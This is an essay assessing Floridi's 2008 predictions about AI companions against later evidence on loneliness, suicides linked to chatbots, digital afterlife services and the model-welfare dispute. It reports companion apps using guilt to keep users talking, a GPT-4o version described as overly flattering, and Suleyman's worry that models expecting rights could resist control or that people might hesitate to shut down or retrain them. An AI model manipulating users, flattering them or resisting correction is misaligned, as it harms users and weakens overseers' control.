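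For chatbots, the most favourable evidence comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, which lasted a week, the chatbot reduced loneliness each day. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. The experiments measured how people felt soon after a short conversation, and a week is too short to show whether they began to see less of their friends.

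OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, which Cathy Fang and colleagues reported in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, which is hardly enough for a friendship.

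Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing companionship itself in trials with 3,532 people, also reported in 2025. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and became most attached to it. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, though some continued to want it. Together with De Freitas's results, this suggests that a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly without leaving the person better off after a month. We can't learn much from either study about people who have had a companion for years.

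### Courts, laws and free companions

Average effects may also hide rare but terrible ones. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of intimate conversations with one of its characters. The company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in certain circumstances, to tell users that they are not talking to a person. California also requires reminders to take a break for users the operator knows are minors. The disclosure rules address the deception that worried Sparrow, but they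 will do little for someone who loves a companion she already knows is a program.

Governments have begun to give companions away, roughly as Floridi hoped when he pointed to Britain's Motability Scheme. He was concerned with disabled people, while the new schemes mostly serve older people who live alone. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, to more than 800 residents. It later reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness, which is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Local governments in South Korea have given out thousands of Hyodol dolls, which talk to their owners and remind them to take their medicine. The American company Tombot is seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration for its robot dog, Jennie. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) attacks the robot dog as an imposter.

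Sparrow had anticipated such subsidies, and they did not reassure him. He thought families and governments would buy robots because this was cheaper than changing how society treats old people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, add that it is unethical to try to substitute robots for genuine social interaction. The objection is strong where an agency cuts visits to pay for robots, but much weaker where nobody was going to visit.

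### Floridi's later warning

Floridi has become much more worried. In *L'IA e la pareidolia semantica* (2025), an article for the Italian edition of *Harvard Business Review*, he coins the term "semantic pareidolia". Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds, and semantic pareidolia is the tendency to see understanding, feeling or consciousness in an AI system that has none. An English version, *AI and Semantic Pareidolia* (2025), followed within weeks. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Pareidolia* lists it as published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026.

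Floridi expects the tendency to grow because people spend more of their lives online, are lonelier and more credulous, and use AI systems that keep improving. He also blames large companies, which exploit it for commercial reasons. His main example is Replika, whose users, he says, become deeply attached because they believe it feels empathy or affection. He worries about manipulation and about artificial relationships replacing authentic ones. He expects the danger to increase when companies put chatbots into realistic bodies, and cites the growing market for sex dolls.

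This is close to what Sparrow wrote in 2002, including the doubtful claim that attachment depends on a false belief. It also fits badly with Floridi's call at the end of the 2008 paper for an approach that treats synthetic forms of existence and behaviour "as authentic and genuine". He could say that a chatbot is a genuine artefact and a counterfeit friend, but he did not draw that distinction in 2008, and the paper gives no reason to be wary of companions.

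Floridi still allows for harmless play, as when people joke that their robot vacuum cleaner has a boyfriend without believing it. With chatbots he thinks the line between playing and believing is harder to keep, and he fears that the last stage will be idolatry, with AI as a god and the companies as its priests. His evidence for this last stage is thin, consisting of a few groups that he admits are marginal, among them Way of the Future, a church of AI that closed in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. There is better evidence for the earlier stage, in which play turns into belief. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a chatbot shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, and those whose chatbot sought a relationship saw it more as a friend and less as a tool.

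The point about commercial incentives has good support too. De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, around four in ten of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic to keep them there, such as guilt or a hint of something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking for much longer, sometimes out of anger or curiosity.

Floridi hopes that companies will see responsible design as a competitive advantage. He praises Anthropic for designing its model, Claude, to remind people that it is artificial, and OpenAI for its disclaimers and its limits on one-sided attachments. OpenAI was an unfortunate example, because it had already described a version of its GPT-4o model as "overly flattering or agreeable". Lee and colleagues also recount that in October 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would offer mature content to adults, then abandoned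 the plan the following March amid concern about emotional over-attachment.

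## Companions as keepers of memory, and the fourth revolution

Owners have another reason to become attached to a companion if it keeps the record of their lives. In 2007 Floridi asked whether people would be content with a duplicate or would want the original device that had held the memories, scratches included. He also asked whether "memory hackers" would appear. The 2008 paper omits both points but keeps the broader questions, including what to erase and how people will forgive.

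No companion yet records a whole life, but some products record large parts of one. Bee, a wearable microphone whose maker Amazon bought in 2025, transcribes its owner's conversations through the day. Microsoft's Recall saves images of a computer's screen every few seconds so that the user can search them later. Soon after Microsoft announced Recall in 2024, security researchers found that an early version kept its database unencrypted, which would have made it easy for memory hackers to read. Microsoft held back the general release until the following spring.

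Floridi's point about forgiveness is less convincing, at least in the case he mentions. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted amnesty only to people who fully disclosed what they had done, so the country tried to forgive by making a record. Forgiveness may require people to stop bringing the matter up, but they can do that even if a record survives. The risk is that a companion will bring up an old quarrel unprompted.

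Who may edit the record is partly a legal question, and Floridi later worked on it. He sat on the advisory council that Google set up in 2014, after the European Union's highest court ruled that people could have some search results about themselves removed. The Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead and leaves rules about their data to each member state, so an owner's rights over the record are least certain after she dies and her companion remains.

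O'Hara (2010), in *Arius in Cyberspace*, asks whether such a companion would be separate from its owner, whom he calls its "original". It would hold a great deal of information from her point of view, much of it available nowhere else, and might imitate her way of speaking. People already do some of their thinking with the help of symbols, tools and other people, so O'Hara doubts there is a sharp line between a person and the technology she thinks with. He offers this as an uncertainty to explore, not as a prediction. If he is right, wiping a companion after its owner's funeral would be more like disposing of her remains than throwing out a diary.

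### Simulating the dead

Floridi came to a similar view in his work with Carl Öhman, then a researcher at Oxford. In *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), they divided the firms that make money from dead people's data into four kinds. Some manage the information a person leaves behind, some send messages on her behalf after her death, some host memorials, and some offer to re-create her. Öhman and Floridi proposed modelling the regulation of all four on the conventions for archaeological exhibitions, since museums also display the remains of people who can no longer object. In the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, the idea is to treat online remains as an extension of the human body.

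Öhman and Floridi worried mainly about commercial incentives. A firm that sells conversations with a dead man will earn more from a version of him that customers enjoy, so it has a reason to alter how he is portrayed. They regard such alterations as a violation of human dignity. None of this is in the 2008 paper, where the companion seems to belong to its owner and no company has an interest in what it says.

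Replika, the companion chatbot that Floridi now uses as a warning, grew out of a simulation of this kind. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, trained a program on the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. HereAfter AI interviews people while they are alive and lets their relatives put questions to the recordings. In late 2025, the app 2wai advertised talking avatars of dead relatives, made from about three minutes of video.

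Floridi had expected the simulation to need "a life-time recording" of a person's voice, experiences, opinions and documents. It needed far less, because a large language model can already imitate how people in general talk, and a few samples are enough to make it sound more like one person. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, from a short description and some of her messages. He knew he was talking to a program, as Floridi had foreseen when he wrote that people might talk to a dead person's companion while "deliberately disregarding" the difference. Floridi did not foresee that simulations would contain less of the dead person as they became easier to make. A companion built from three minutes of video consists almost entirely of other people's words, so it is a poor way to become "e-mmortal".

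There is little evidence on how these services affect the bereaved. In one of the few studies of actual users, published in 2023, Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had turned to chatbots, some of them to simulate the person they had lost. The mourners generally found this helpful. Some valued the chance to finish a conversation that death had cut short, or to talk about their grief without wearing out their friends. But ten volunteers cannot show how common such benefits are, and people harmed by a simulation may have been less willing to take part.

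In 2024, two Cambridge researchers, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, described how simulations of the dead could go wrong. In one scenario, a simulated grandmother starts recommending a food delivery service. In another, an elderly parent secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription that the children cannot cancel. The researchers propose that firms get consent from both the person simulated and the people who will talk to the simulation, and that they offer a dignified way to retire it, perhaps a digital funeral. These proposals are a practical answer to Floridi's question about companions that outlive their owners.

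### Freud's three blows, and a fourth

Floridi's last question about memory stewards concerns their effect on people's identities, and he goes straight from there to the fourth revolution. He took the list of earlier revolutions from Freud, who drew it up in 1917 to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, the English translation (Freud, 1920), describes three wounds to humanity's self-love. The first two came from Copernicus and Darwin. The third and most painful came from psychoanalysis, which taught that "the Ego is not master in its own house". Freud's explanation, that people resist the theory because it hurts, was convenient for him as its founder.

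Each of Freud's blows destroys a definite belief. It is harder to say which belief Turing destroyed, and Floridi has given more than one answer. In 2010 he said it was the belief that we are "disconnected and stand-alone material entities". In a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, he said it was the belief that we are at the centre of the world of information, where ordinary artefacts now outperform us "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". These beliefs are different. Being outperformed may be humbling, but it does not show that we are informational organisms, and someone could accept that she is one without ever having lost to a machine.

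Floridi wrote that letter in reply to a hostile review of his book *The 4th Revolution* by the philosopher John Searle. Searle mainly objected that the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious exist whatever anyone thinks about them, whereas information depends on conscious minds. Floridi answered that he was claiming only that we now understand the world informationally, not that the world in itself is informational. Biologists, for example, treat DNA as a code, and psychologists compare the mind to software. Searle called this claim trivial because every way of conceiving the world gives us information about it.

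That is too quick, since people did not always think of heredity as a code, and the claim that they now do is a substantial historical one. But if Floridi gives this answer, he loses the comparison with Copernicus. The Earth goes round the Sun whatever people believe, whereas a habit of describing ourselves in terms of our most impressive machines may pass when the machines change, as earlier comparisons of the body to clockwork did.

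Searle also complained that Turing never mentioned inforgs or the infosphere. This objection matters less, because a scientist can change how people see themselves without drawing the conclusion himself, as Copernicus did, though he never wrote about wounded self-love.

The spread of companions could at most change what people are willing to believe, which is all that Floridi's prediction requires. It would not be evidence that human beings are informational organisms, just as the popularity of a robot dog is not evidence that it is a dog. Freud's essay gives some reason to study the acceptance of an idea separately from its truth. He points out that Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, and that the blow fell only when the idea "achieved general recognition". But that recognition followed from astronomy, whereas Floridi expects people to accept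 his idea through buying companions, and they can get used to a false idea in that way as easily as to a true one.

### Mazlish, Byron and Floridi's replies

In 1967, the historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth item to Freud's list in an essay called "The Fourth Discontinuity", which he later expanded into a book. He thought people would have to give up the belief that they are fundamentally different from machines. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, people differ from machines only in degree, and may turn into a new species, *Homo comboticus*, as they grow more mechanical.

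Floridi learned of Mazlish's work in 2010, when an audience member mentioned it at a talk he gave at Yale. He admitted this the same year in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (Floridi, 2010), his replies to critics in a special issue, edited by Hilmi Demir, on his philosophy of technology. He also listed other candidates for the fourth revolution, including Einstein and the discovery of DNA. He said that his own revolution was about interpreting ourselves as informational organisms, and "most emphatically not" about building machines that might be confused with their makers or overtake them.

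Floridi's view is more robust than Mazlish's, which depends on machines coming close to people. Floridi needs only a single vocabulary that applies to both, so his view would hold even if no companion were intelligent. But a shared vocabulary proves very little. We can describe both a person and a stone in terms of mass, for example, without learning much about one from the other.

Of the papers in the special issue, Michael Byron's *Floridi's fourth revolution and the demise of ethics* (2010) dealt most directly with companions. Byron accepted that the revolution was coming, and argued that it would make it possible to engineer human nature and would end traditional ethical theory. Floridi replied that Byron had given companions too much weight, but conceded that this might be his own fault for relying on them so heavily. He now wrote that the revolution was "more about social networks today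 than about futuristic robots". He dismissed speculation about the moral responsibilities of future artificial agents as a distraction from the challenges people would actually face.

The concession is sensible, but it undermines much of the 2008 paper, which had argued that companions would persuade people to accept the fourth revolution. If social networks can do this as well or better, companions are one illustration among many. Horner, in *Social computing and the fourth revolution*, doubts that the word "revolution" is useful at all, and questions the assumption that ethical problems must come from something radically new. The example of memory stewards partly supports him, since families argued over diaries and letters long before such stewards existed, and Floridi himself says that the stewards will make old problems worse as well as create new ones.

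In his reply to another contributor, Massimo Durante, Floridi describes human beings as "Nature's beautiful mistake", the only parts of the universe that are conscious of themselves and can give meaning to the rest, and he makes them its stewards. In Public Seminar he adds that we are the only narrative agents we know of. These claims raise a further difficulty for the idea that humanity has suffered a fourth demotion. Turing seems to have removed us from the centre of information processing but left us at the centre of meaning, a position many people would value more.

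### What people believe about chatbots

Companions are now ordinary goods, so it should be possible to check whether people have become less reluctant, but the available surveys mostly measure whether people think chatbots have minds. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism’s Revenge*, discusses two of them. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences, and only about a third ruled it out completely. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed people in more than seventy countries and found that over a third had at some point felt that an AI system understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Small adjustments, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, impressed these people more than displays of sympathy did.

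These figures are less dramatic than they sound. A person who gives ChatGPT a low score for experience has not said that it is conscious, and people can feel that a chatbot understands without believing it on reflection. Shevlin distinguishes playful talk of machine minds from sincere claims that people would stand by. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 838 Americans how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent among 582 AI researchers, so most people seem too unsure to rule it out.

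Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more frequently attributed more experience to it. This fits the idea that familiarity changes people's views, but people who already attributed experience to ChatGPT may have used it more.

Even a large rise in such beliefs would not confirm Floridi's prediction, because seeing a mind in a machine is different from seeing oneself as an informational organism, or inforg. A religious owner might decide that her companion has a soul, like hers, and think that information has nothing to do with it. A neuroscientist might regard his own brain as an information processor and still think his chatbot has no mind. Floridi himself holds that we are inforgs but that chatbots understand nothing. Testing the prediction would require asking people how they see themselves, before and after they had lived with a companion for some time.

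Floridi expected people to lose their reluctance to relax the boundary between themselves and machines, but the closest evidence points the other way. In experiments published in 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that participants who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. Reading an article is different from living with a companion, and the effect may fade, but it suggests that a clever machine can make people draw that boundary more firmly.

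### The quarrel over model welfare

Something similar is visible among the people who build these systems. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its model, Claude. In it, the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. In October it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that the rule does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, and that Anthropic enforces it with a 2025 feature that lets Claude end a conversation.

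Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects to all of this. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he calls AI systems "internally hollow" and thinks that consciousness very probably requires a living body. He argues that Anthropic trains Claude on speculation about its inner life, then treats Claude's repeating that speculation as a sign that it may have some truth to it. He warns that a system that expects to have rights may be impossible to control. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he has said Microsoft will not take comparable measures.

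The argument about circularity is a good reason to ignore what Claude says about itself, but it does not show that Claude isn't conscious, and Suleyman grants that the science of consciousness is unsettled. Neither side argues as Floridi predicted, and nobody in the dispute appeals to the idea that people and programs are both informational organisms. Anthropic is cautious because Claude might have interests, while Suleyman bases his opposition on a distinction between living things and artefacts. His company sells its own assistant, Copilot, as an AI companion, so treating companions as commodities has evidently not softened his view of what separates us from them.

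The dispute also tests the ecological approach with which the 2008 paper ends. In the 2010 replies, Floridi explains that everything that exists deserves some minimal respect by default, which other considerations can override. He compares this to the presumption of innocence, and writes that if we are wrong to include artefacts in our moral concern, "nothing morally wrong will have happened". Suleyman warns that such a mistake could do harm, for example if people hesitate to switch off or retrain a dangerous system because they think they owe it something. Floridi can answer that safety overrides a minimal respect, but then he has to give up the claim that being too generous does no harm.

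### "Authentic and genuine", or a new animism?

Floridi's 2008 call to treat synthetic behaviour as "authentic and genuine" seems at first to conflict with his 2025 conversation in Public Seminar. There he compares people who think that AI understands them to people who hear trees whispering and conclude that the forest has wishes. He calls this "a new form of animism that we should not endorse".

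The two positions are consistent in principle. An animist respects a tree because she thinks there is a spirit in it, whereas Floridi respects it because it exists. He would respect a companion for the same reason, without attributing a mind to either. He was already calling companions toasters in the paper that described their behaviour as authentic. On this reading, a dishwasher genuinely washes dishes and a chatbot genuinely produces sentences, but the animist is wrong to infer that somebody is behind them.

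The problem is still that the paper does not distinguish between a genuine artefact and a counterfeit friend. Without that distinction, the call to treat synthetic behaviour as genuine encourages the error that Floridi now attacks. A mourner who took the call literally might accept a simulation of her dead mother as more than a program.

The prediction is harder to defend than the doctrine. Floridi expected that living with companions would teach people something true about themselves, but by 2025 he feared that it was giving them false beliefs about the companions. Both could happen to the same person, though so far there is much better evidence for the false beliefs.
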